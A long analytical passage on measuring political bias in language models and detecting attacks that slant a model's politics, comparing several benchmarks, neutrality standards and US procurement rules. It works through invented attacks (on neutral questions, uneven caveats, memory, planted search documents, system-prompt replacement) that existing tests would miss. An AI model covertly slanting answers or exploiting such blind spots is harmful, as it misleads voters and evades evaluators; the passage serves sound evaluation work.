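*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the best-known test of this kind. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair concern the same contentious topic, such as healthcare policy, but one is written from a left-leaning perspective and the other from a right-leaning one. The pairs cover nine types of task. Some prompts ask for an argument, a persuasive essay or a funny story, while others ask the model to evaluate evidence or say whether it would support something.

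A language model then grades the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, is whether the model helped with both requests with similar depth and engagement and equally strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The second, opposing perspectives, is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments. The third is refusals, which Anthropic needs to count separately because a model that refuses both requests in a pair has treated them alike.

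The grader at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic decided each grade by applying a confidence threshold to the probability the model assigned to its next token (a word or part of a word), rather than having it write out a verdict. The published scores are averages that weight every pair equally, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic.

In Anthropic's November 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The models ranked differently on the other measures. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers, compared with 34% for Grok 4, but it also refused 5% of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none. The test conditions were not quite the same for every model, since Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini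 without one.

More recent Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, Opus 5. In October, Anthropic gave a figure of 99% for each of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as reported by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) notes that the pages it checked gave no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that run. The site also ran 36 pairs, and a judge from another developer rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. These results are compatible with 99% but support it only weakly, because 34 out of 36 would also be unsurprising for a model whose true rate was 85%.

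A baseline of 99% suits an attack test because the score has plenty of room to fall. But each pair either passes or fails, so an attack that made every pair slightly less balanced could leave the score at 99% if it pushed few of them over the threshold.

The grader determines how much imbalance a pair can have and still pass. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs that both graded, and Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 for 94%. In a similar test with human graders, agreement was only 85%. But most pairs pass, so much of that agreement could be chance. If each grader passes 90% of pairs, 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.56, and the graders would still disagree often about the pairs that might fail, which matter most.

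An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains part of the disagreement. On a subsample of 250 prompts, the two graders differed most over Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read the answers. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was notably clearer and more persuasive. It had also passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but said only that the issue was complex. Claude failed both kinds of pair. A slant attack could plausibly produce either kind, so a tester using the more lenient grader could miss the attack's intended effect.

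Anthropic doesn't present its threshold as the only defensible one. It points out that models would rarely pass a test that required "although" to appear at the same place in both answers, and that a test comparing only length would miss one-sided word choice. An even-handedness score is therefore hard to interpret without the grader's instructions, which Anthropic has published along with the prompts.

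### OpenAI's five slants and five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test that compares answers to differently worded questions. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five per topic: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question contains a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one contains a claim that the country is being invaded. OpenAI's standard is that the user's slant may affect the tone of an answer but not its reasoning, coverage or facts.

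GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1, where a lower score is better, on five axes:

- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: it repeats and amplifies the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: it presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: it emphasises one legitimate viewpoint and neglects others, although the user didn't request a one-sided answer.
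- Political refusals: it declines a political question without a good reason.

Of the OpenAI models tested, all now old, the earlier ones did worst, with scores of up to 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The more lasting result is that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. A model's score therefore partly reflects the strictness of the rubric, not just bias. Testers can score the reference answers alongside the model's to see roughly how low a good answer can score.

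Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias, and argued that the axes instead target behaviours such as voicing political opinions and amplifying the user's emotional language. That is a fair description of the rubric, but it also makes the rubric useful for testing an attack, since separate scores for named behaviours show what the attack changed.

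But the total score doesn't show which side a model favors. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Suppose a model scores 0.20 for bias on charged liberal prompts and 0.10 on charged conservative ones, almost entirely because it echoes the user. An attack that reversed the two scores would make the model encourage conservatives more than liberals, but the average would stay at 0.15. Separate scores for each kind of prompt aren't enough either, because escalating a liberal user's complaint moves an answer to the left, while invalidating it moves the answer to the right. The tester therefore has to check each axis for each prompt slant.

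OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. A tester should avoid using all answers as the denominator, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one sampled week were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An attack that tilted every conversation about the election would have affected about one conversation in 200 in the sampled week and more than one in 20 on Election Day, though it was no stronger. The share of political answers that it tilted would have been 100% both times.

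### Polarized Contrastive Pairs and covert bias

Phan and colleagues designed their benchmark to find what they call covert political bias, in which a model treats the two sides unevenly without openly taking a position. In one of their examples, a user asked GPT-5.5 for a critique of Christianity, and it wrote a long list of harms that it attributed to the religion and its institutions. When the request was about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique that blamed extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations.

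The benchmark, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, has 50 pairs of subjects, including socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to explain how each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in response to five templates for each description. One template begins "Argue that", and another ends with "Don't hold back!" Fifty pairs, four descriptions and five templates give 1,000 matched pairs of answers.

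The researchers score the answers in two ways. For sentiment consistency, an LLM judge compares the two answers in a pair for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques. The techniques include burying a fact in the middle of a paragraph, writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it, and hedging inconvenient facts more heavily than convenient ones. The judge then marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For helpfulness consistency, the judge reads each answer separately and marks it as helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful. Both scores are averages, expressed as percentages.

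Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can do well on either one for the wrong reason. A model that hedges everything treats both sides alike, so it scores well on sentiment consistency, but its answers are of little use. A model that adopts whatever framing the prompt suggests scores well on helpfulness, but the researchers expect it to score badly on sentiment consistency. This second prediction is less obvious, because a model that wrote equally blatant propaganda for both sides would be consistent, and a judge that compared only the two answers should give it full marks. It would lose marks only if its propaganda was more skilful for one side, or if the judge penalised manipulative writing as such.

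The table shows the results from May 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge on the first two measures. The last column gives Phan and colleagues' scores on Anthropic's prompt pairs, where they ran that test.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
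| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

Three models score 90% or 91% for even-handedness but only 38% to 41% for sentiment consistency. These figures are compatible because Anthropic's grader checks whether both sides got comparable help, while the sentiment judge can mark a pair down for any of 38 reasons and presumably gives half marks for "slight bias". The prompts also differ, and "Tell me how bad capitalism is" invites loaded language more than a request to evaluate evidence does. Still, the gap suggests that an attack could make a model's rhetoric much more lopsided before the even-handedness score fell. Qwen3-14B, the small open model that the researchers used for their training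 experiment, matches DeepSeek V4 Pro on even-handedness at 82% but scores 12 points lower on sentiment consistency.

Equal-treatment tests also pick up differences that a scale of political positions misses. When Phan and colleagues had models choose between policy proposals and placed them on an axis with American politicians, GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and the untrained Qwen3-14B −8.1, both on the Democratic side. On that axis the two are practically the same model. Yet GPT-5.5 was 17 points ahead on sentiment consistency and almost 25 points ahead on helpfulness. (The politicians' positions are themselves simulations by another language model, so the axis is a rough one.)

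Perhaps the most useful result for attack testers is that someone who tracks only the average score can miss changes caused by a system prompt. Anthropic gives Claude instructions about political even-handedness on its website but not when developers use the model directly. When Phan and colleagues added those instructions to Opus 4.7 and repeated the test, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two barely moved, from 51.8% to 51.6%.

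The same result matters for any attack that replaces the system prompt, because removing Anthropic's instructions from Opus 4.7 would lower its sentiment consistency by about 11 points even if the attacker's replacement text had nothing to do with politics. The non-political control should therefore also replace the original instructions, rather than add harmless text to them. Anthropic publishes safety results for Claude Fable 5.1 both with and without a system prompt, and a tester could report slant-attack results the same way.

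### Which side gained

None of these scores was designed for attacks, and a tester first has to add a sign to show which side the model favors. Suppose a model helps liberals slightly more than conservatives, and an attacker wants to move it to the right. If the attack removes the imbalance exactly, it has succeeded, but the even-handedness score goes up.

Another problem with helpfulness consistency is that, despite its name, it averages scores for single answers and doesn't compare the two sides. Suppose a model scores 90% on requests from both sides, and an attack lowers its score on liberal requests to 60% while leaving conservative ones at 90%. The overall score falls to 75%. It would also fall to 75% if a badly written but apolitical system prompt made every answer vaguer and lowered both sides to 75%.

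Both problems disappear if the tester keeps the two sides separate:

treatment gap = average score for the target side − average score for the other side

attack effect = treatment gap after − treatment gap before

In the example, the attack has an effect of 30 points and the vague system prompt has none. For the model that began by favouring liberals, the gap might go from −10 to 0, an effect of 10 points toward the target. The score in the formula can be helpfulness, length, the number of arguments or any other measure of how well the model served the request. The tester reverses the sign for refusals or caveats, because they make an answer less useful to the person who wanted it.

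The sentiment judge could also record the direction of bias along with the amount, because Phan and colleagues' list already shows which side each technique favours.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the formula. An attack may target a single person, as Min and colleagues' did. In Polarized Contrastive Pairs, each pair of subjects accounts for 20 of the 1,000 comparisons. If an attack on one politician changed all 20 from "no bias" to "frequent bias", the largest possible change, sentiment consistency would fall by 2 points. Anthropic warns that its results may fluctuate between runs by more than the reported margins of error, so a tester could easily dismiss such a fall as noise. Testing for a narrow attack requires pairs built around its target, with the standard benchmark as a check for side effects.

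### An attack that a paired test misses

In this invented example, an attack affects only a model's answers to neutral questions, such as "What does rent control do?" A tester has 200 of these questions and 200 matched pairs of requests, such as a letter for rent control and a letter against it. An LLM judge scores the answers to the neutral questions from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a second judge decides whether the responses to each pair are even-handed.

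| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average stance on neutral questions | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Pairs judged even-handed | 190 of 200 | 189 of 200 |

After the attack, the model's account of rent control opens with housing shortages and mentions protected tenants near the end, but the model still writes a good letter in favour of rent control when asked. The paired test correctly finds that both sides get equal help. It misses the attack because each request specifies the position to argue for. A neutral question lets the model choose which way to lean, but it has no opposing version to compare it with.

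This weakness matters more because people don't mostly use chatbots for partisan essays. Anthropic's October analysis of 250,000 conversations found that people more often wanted information to help them reach their own conclusions, such as where candidates stand on an issue. Only about 0.01% of US conversations involved a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Its December analysis found that users were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. A voter who knows nothing about a ballot measure may have little information beyond a chatbot's slanted summary.

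Existing paired tests might partly detect an attack like this. Some of Anthropic's prompts have the model evaluate evidence or say what it would support, and a tilt could show up in those answers. OpenAI's set is better suited to detecting it because one question in five is neutral and the asymmetric-coverage axis applies directly. But averaging in the other questions would dilute the effect. If the attack raised the bias score on neutral questions from 0.05 to 0.30 and changed nothing else, the overall score would rise by only 0.05, not much more than the difference between o3 and GPT-4o. The tester should therefore report the neutral questions separately and add a stance score to show the direction of the tilt.

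### An attack that a stance score misses

The reverse can happen too. In a second invented example, the tester has 100 pairs of requests for opinion pieces, such as one for stricter gun laws and one for looser ones. The attack, which is meant to help the left, makes the model add a caveat (such as "although researchers disagree about this") to more of the right-wing pieces and fewer of the left-wing ones.

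| Measure | Left-wing pieces, before | Right-wing pieces, before | Left-wing pieces, after | Right-wing pieces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stance score | −8 | +8 | −8 | +8 |
| Share with a caveat | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The stance scores don't change, because every piece still argues plainly for the position that the user requested. A caveat might slightly lower a right-wing piece's score on a sensitive scale, but Fu and colleagues' rubric puts every openly partisan text in its top band, so the score would stay the same. Reading a single piece doesn't reveal the attack either, because half of the pieces had a caveat before the attack, and a caveat about gun research is usually true.

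Comparing the two sides shows the attack clearly. The difference in caveats between right-wing and left-wing pieces rises from zero to 60 percentage points, and with 100 pairs the margin of error is only about 11 points. But the overall share of pieces with a caveat stays at 50%. Anthropic's opposing-perspectives score is also an overall share, so it would not change, even though it counts the feature that the attack altered. The even-handedness grader might detect the imbalance, but GPT-5's leniency toward unequally persuasive answers suggests that testers shouldn't rely on it. The sentiment judge is the most likely to detect it, because it reads both pieces together and uneven hedging is one of the things it checks for.

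Even a judge that reads both answers can miss bias that appears only in longer conversations. Anthropic's prompts and those of Phan and colleagues each get a single answer, with no conversation before or after. Phan and colleagues point out that a user may mention a political opinion in passing and get worse help many turns later. An attack that works through stored information about the user could cause this while leaving every single-turn pair balanced. To detect it, a tester would have to run matched conversations that differ only in the passing remark, then compare how well the model helps each user with an ordinary task, such as planning a budget.

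## Whether a neutral baseline exists, and whether an attack score needs one

Two testers can agree that an attack moved a model's answers to the right but disagree about whether it spoiled a neutral model or corrected a left-wing one. They define neutral differently, and they can't settle which definition to use by improving the instrument.

Aldahoul and colleagues would rather drop the idea of political bias. They point out that in statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. A thermometer that reads 21 degrees in a room at 20 degrees has a bias of one degree, which we can check with a better thermometer. Political bias is instead measured against neutrality, which has no settled definition.

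This is a good argument against calling a model biased without naming a reference point. It is weaker against a claim that names one, such as that a model's answers are to the left of the median American voter's. Aldahoul and colleagues make such claims themselves, without calling the median voter neutral.

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, object to the word "bias" for a different reason. They reserve it for thinking that is inaccurate, prejudiced or closed to debate. They call a preference for some political principles over others an epistemic difference, and say that debate depends on such differences. Under their definition, as under Phan and colleagues', a model can hold a strong opinion without being biased.

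### The median voter and the midpoint between the parties

People who want a model to represent the public often have the median voter in mind, the person with half the electorate on either side. The mathematical justification is that no other position on the scale is closer to voters on average. Others would put neutral halfway between the two parties.

The median voter and the midpoint between the parties are different points on the scale that Aldahoul and colleagues built from American survey answers, though they would coincide if voters were spread evenly between the parties. If 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, the median voter is near 0.30, while the midpoint is 0.50 by definition. Suppose an attack moves a model from 0.30 to 0.50. The model has gone from neutral to right-leaning if the baseline is the median voter, but from left-leaning to neutral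 if the baseline is the midpoint. The shift is 0.20 to the right with either baseline.

Part of the gap between 0.30 and 0.50 may come from the survey's choice of questions. If it had asked more questions on which most Americans give the conservative answer, the median voter would have scored closer to strong Republicans. Another instrument, the Pew Ideology Index, scores respondents between −10 and +10 based on ten forced choices. Neuman and colleagues note that the public's mean and median on it have stayed near zero, so the typical American is practically at the midpoint.

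Neuman and colleagues gave seven models a dozen ideology scales and report that the results would be nearly identical whether they measured political lean from the scales' midpoints or from the typical American's scores. However, they had the models estimate the typical American's scores, so this is weak evidence that the two reference points agree in general.

Most of the models' positions in Aldahoul and colleagues' study were so far to the left that the choice between 0.30 and 0.50 as neutral hardly matters. Counting each model's position on each issue separately, about half were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. On healthcare, climate, welfare and government spending, a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On guns, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats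 and strong Republicans, and there the choice can decide which side of neutral a model is on.

The median voter and the midpoint between the parties can both move over time. A model that always matched the median voter would have to change its answers whenever public opinion changed, and a model halfway between the parties would have to move right if the Republicans did and the Democrats stayed where they were. A tester who compares attacks from different years should therefore use the reference population from a single year, or changes among voters will look like changes in the attack.

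### Readers, matched requests and reference answers

*AI's Political Architecture*, by Andrew Hall, also proposes defining neutrality by public opinion, but by how people judge the answers rather than by their own political positions. Under this proposal, an answer is neutral if readers across the parties don't find it slanted. When models were asked whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty, readers rated the answer from one of Alibaba's Qwen models as quite left-slanted, the one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted, and Gemini's as neutral. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could both accept Gemini's answer as neutral without agreeing on the issue.

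Hall defends this standard on grounds of legitimacy, since he wants the American people to set the default rather than have governments or a few chief executives choose a worldview for everyone else. But Republicans see more left-wing slant than Democrats do in the same answers, so someone still has to decide how to weight each group's ratings. Counting every person equally favours the larger party, while giving the two parties equal weight means each member of the smaller party has more say.

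The equal-treatment view makes neutrality a relation between answers. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call one version of it uniform neutrality and write it as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model's response, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user or the setting. If someone asks where to register to vote, the model should be equally informative in a liberal state and a conservative one. It should also express a similar sentiment when asked about Trump as when asked about Obama. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass this test and still give biased answers, since everyone may receive the same biased answer.

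Equal treatment also depends on which sides the tester compares. A tester who pairs requests from Democrats and Republicans is treating those two parties as the sides that deserve equal help. A socialist or a libertarian could reasonably object that this choice excludes them.

Other researchers describe a good answer and measure how far the model's answer is from it, as OpenAI did with its reference answers. This gives the tester a concrete target for every question, including those with no obvious midpoint. But the target depends on the judgment of the people who write it, and others can dispute that judgment. Fisher and colleagues chose a desired type of response for each category of question in their small benchmark, and they call those choices subjective. Hall wants outside organisations to check how clearly companies explain their standards, but warns against an "expert"-driven monoculture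 in what counts as evidence or truth.

### Can something impossible be a matter of degree?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be politically neutral. In their view, the idea of neutrality already affirms values such as tolerance and civility, and so gives priority to some viewpoints. Moderate views between left and right are also a political position. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

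These points differ in strength. Moderation is a position, so no answer about a contested policy is free of politics, but a position can still be equally far from two others, which is all some people mean by neutral. The point about inaction is harder to answer, because a model that declines to discuss a proposed law leaves the existing law unchallenged. On verification, a tester can score the text of an answer without knowing its consequences or the developer's intentions, as long as the tester claims to have measured only the text.

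Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model could:

- refuse;
- give related information without answering directly;
- set out all the reasonable views;
- take a side and label the bias.

A whole system could approximate neutrality if it treated all users alike, reflected each user's own politics, or came with a public account of its leanings. A final approximation applies to the market, where models with different slants would balance one another.

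Comparing degrees of neutrality requires a shared standard, which the eight approximations don't provide. Builders can say which of two imperfect floors is flatter because they agree on what flat means. Some of the approximations conflict. For example, an attack that made a model agree with every user's politics would take it further from treating users alike and closer to reflecting them. Others have almost nothing in common, such as refusing to answer and surveying all reasonable views. "More neutral" therefore has no clear meaning until the tester says which approximation it refers to.

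Fisher and colleagues accept much of this, since they present the eight as trade-offs rather than steps toward one goal. In their comparison, refusal and setting out all reasonable views both do well on fairness. Refusal also does well on safety and clarity but badly on usefulness and the user's freedom to get information, while setting out all reasonable views does the opposite. They also allow that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept the values behind it. This seems right, and it means researchers can honestly use a neutral standard in an attack test if they name the standard and the values it assumes.

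### Accuracy and false balance

An answer that gives both sides equal space can mislead when the evidence favours one of them. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". *AI’s Political Architecture* gives an extreme example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the decision to the user, a problem Google quickly fixed.

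From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. Critics argued that it led many stations to avoid controversial topics, because they would have had to give airtime to everyone with an opinion. They also objected that neutrality tends to protect the status quo from new ideas.

For such reasons, some people consider the most accurate answer the most neutral one, even if it pleases only one party. Hall wants a model to say so when the evidence is overwhelming, but to explain the main views and be open about uncertainty when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is enormously difficult.

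False balance can mislead a tester who uses a judge's scores as easily as one who relies on readers. Suppose a model answers that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and a judge scores the answer −3 because American liberals are more likely to say so. An attack then makes the model answer that scientists are evenly divided, and the judge scores that answer 0. A tester who measures distance from the centre will record an improvement, even though the attack has replaced a true statement with a false one.

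The right amount of balance also depends on the question. Fisher and colleagues asked models about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Both models are now old, and a language model classified the answers, with labels that matched human judgments 75% of the time in a small check. Someone who defines neutrality as presenting all reasonable views could rate Claude higher on the same results.

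Accuracy can't be the only standard, because an accurate answer can still lean politically, as the minimum-wage answers do. But checking for accuracy can keep a tester from mistakenly praising an attack for moving false answers into the middle.

### What the US government means by neutral

The US government now defines neutrality in its rules for buying language models. Under President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally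 build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's examples of bad behaviour involve three different standards. According to the order, one model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a failure of accuracy. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, which is unequal treatment. A third asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This is a value judgment, and the order objects to its content.

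The order is also one-sided, because it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts but names no right-wing dogma. The think tank Brookings describes Trump's view as the inverse of the Biden administration's, which emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination in the government's use of AI.

Later guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It suggests that agencies with greater needs ask vendors for bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

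The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closest to something a tester could use. By default, a system must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for this, with prompt pairs where feasible, and fix at no extra cost any material bias the government finds. But read literally, "viewpoint" includes false ones, and the same clause requires accuracy. The department doesn't explain which principle takes precedence when they conflict.

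The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has retreated further. Its March 2026 draft banned partisan or ideological judgments and named DEI as an example of a dogma. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for what counts as ideological content. After a revised draft in June, a coalition of contractors complained that its members generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality", as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

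*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version of GSA's contract clause, effective from 19 October, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, and the government still reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. That requires a before-and-after comparison, as an attack test does, but a contractor can't tell whether bias has increased without knowing what the government would count as unbiased.

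The Pentagon has kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates. So the two principles were still in force in late 2026, but a vendor selling the same model to the Pentagon and through the GSA could face different wording about neutrality.

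### When left and right are the wrong axis

All these definitions assume that the dispute is between the American left and right. That axis would be of little use for the dispute studied in *Friend or Foe?* by Kamińska and Klynina (2026). They questioned four open models, in Ukrainian, Russian and English, on ten contested narratives from Russia's war against Ukraine. One concerns whether Ukraine has deep roots as a distinct nation or is an artificial creation on historically Russian land. An American conservative and an American liberal could agree on this, and a model that repeats the Kremlin's position might still look moderate on taxes and abortion.

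In one part of Kamińska and Klynina's test, each model had to divide 100% of the probability between two opposing positions. They compare the models with established scholarship, which supports Ukraine's separate history, rather than with the 50–50 midpoint. Suppose an attack lowered a model's probability for that position from 95% to 50%. By that standard, the attack would have moved the model a long way toward Russian disinformation, but anyone who took 50% as neutral would see the result as balanced.

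A tester also can't guess a model's position from the community it was built for. A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. To measure how an attack shifts a model's slant on this subject, a tester would need to base the axis on the local dispute and take a separate baseline in each language.

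### One attack, two verdicts

Suppose a model scores −4 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and an attacker who wants right-leaning answers moves it to 0. A tester who cares about neutrality measures how far the model is from a neutral point, n, before and after:

change in distance = |score after − n| − |score before − n|

If n is 0, the distance falls from 4 to 0, so the attack has improved the model. A tester who measures directed change subtracts the old score from the new one:

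shift = 0 − (−4) = +4

By this measure, the answers moved four points toward the target. If the attacker wanted them at 0, the attack succeeded completely.

The distance score also depends heavily on where the tester puts neutral, as the table shows for the same attack.

| Neutral point | Distance before | Distance after | Verdict from distance | Directed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | Worse by 4 | +4 |
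| −2 | 2 | 2 | No change | +4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | Better by 4 | +4 |
| +2 | 6 | 2 | Better by 4 | +4 |

The last column never changes because subtracting one score from another cancels the neutral point, just as it cancels a judge's constant error. The neutral point does not cancel in the distance formula, because that formula takes absolute values.

A stronger attack can look even more harmless. If it moves the model from −4 to +4 and neutral is 0, the distance from neutral is 4 both before and after, so a tester who measures only distance will report no effect. The directed shift is 8, twice that of the first attack.

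To detect a shift, a tester needs the unattacked model's baseline, the target direction and an axis on which to measure, but not a neutral point. The same is true of equal-treatment tests. A flip rate that counts answers crossing the middle of a scale does need one, because using it means treating the middle as neutral, though the tester may not have meant to choose a neutral point.

Choosing the axis is still a political decision. Someone has to decide whether support for a policy counts as left-wing, usually by looking at which voters or legislators support it. But measuring a shift in a given direction requires much less agreement than judging neutrality, as is also true when readers compare two answers side by side.

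### Telling an attack from a correction

Now suppose that the model's developer, rather than an outsider, moved the score from −4 to 0 by rewriting the system prompt after complaints that the model's answers leaned left. The answers before and after the rewrite could be identical to those before and after the first attack. Any score computed only from the answers would then be the same in both cases, so calling the shift harmful requires a norm, a standard for how the model ought to behave or how people may change it.

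The norm could be one of the definitions of neutral. If the tester believes the median voter is the right standard and scores −2, the model was two points too far left before the change and two points too far right after it. A tester who prefers the midpoint between the parties, at 0, would welcome the result no matter who caused it.

But a norm doesn't have to mention neutrality. It can require permission. An outsider who plants documents in a system's search results has changed a product without its operator's consent, which is objectionable whichever way the answers move. A norm can also require disclosure. The Federal Register text of the executive order directs that vendors be allowed to meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer that shifts a model to the right violates a norm of disclosure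 only if it makes the change secretly. A third norm is accuracy, which the tester can apply without deciding where the political centre is.

These norms can conflict, as when a developer announces a change that makes its model less accurate, or an intruder secretly corrects a model's errors. Most people would probably call the intrusion an attack even if they preferred the new answers, which suggests that permission matters more than neutrality in deciding what counts as an attack. If so, the tester can tell whether a change was an attack from who made it and how, and needs the scores only to measure its effect.

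Testers should report the measurement and the judgment separately. A tester could write that the attack moved the answers four points to the right, that 12 of 200 answers became false, and that the model is as far from the median voter as it was before. A reader who rejects the median voter as a standard can still use the first two results.

### Who shaped the unattacked model

Using the unattacked model as the baseline avoids choosing a neutral point, but the model's developer has already made choices that affect its politics. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude from their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models that the tuning introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan lean. Neuman and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning generally made models more liberal. They attribute the lean to four causes:

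- training text that overrepresents urban, educated, Western writers;
- human raters who reward inclusive and harmless answers;
- the dominance of liberal theories in academic ethics;
- safety training that penalises appeals to authority or purity.

They treat the result as a by-product of training, not of programming errors or the programmers' personal politics. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that the psychological and ethical differences between left and right also shape the goals developers train their models toward. If so, a developer can't avoid a lean just by having no political intentions.

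"Unattacked" therefore means only that nobody has attacked the model since the tester took the baseline. If someone had already tampered with its training data, the resulting slant would be present in both sets of answers, and the tester would subtract it out and report a shift of zero.

A slow change can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose an owner moves a model half a point to the right in each of eight updates. If testers compare each version only with the one before, they find eight small shifts, each of which they might dismiss as noise. The total is four points, as large as the attack in the example. To catch this, testers should keep a dated baseline and compare each new version with both the baseline and the previous version. They should also save the old answers, because a developer can withdraw a closed model at any time.

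Comparing the model with those of other developers would show if someone had pushed it far from the others, but would not expose a lean that they all share. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) collects evidence that models tend to converge on the same political position, including a finding of more than 75% agreement with left-wing parties on Germany's 2025 Wahl-O-Mat.

The base model isn't an untouched starting point either, since its developer chose the text it learned from. Kamińska and Klynina call Google's Gemma 3, from which their other models derive, an "ideologically neutral baseline", but their comparison doesn't need it to be neutral. They measure how later training changed the answers, so Gemma can lean either way as long as it is the common starting point.

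## Whether a worldview has moved or only some answers

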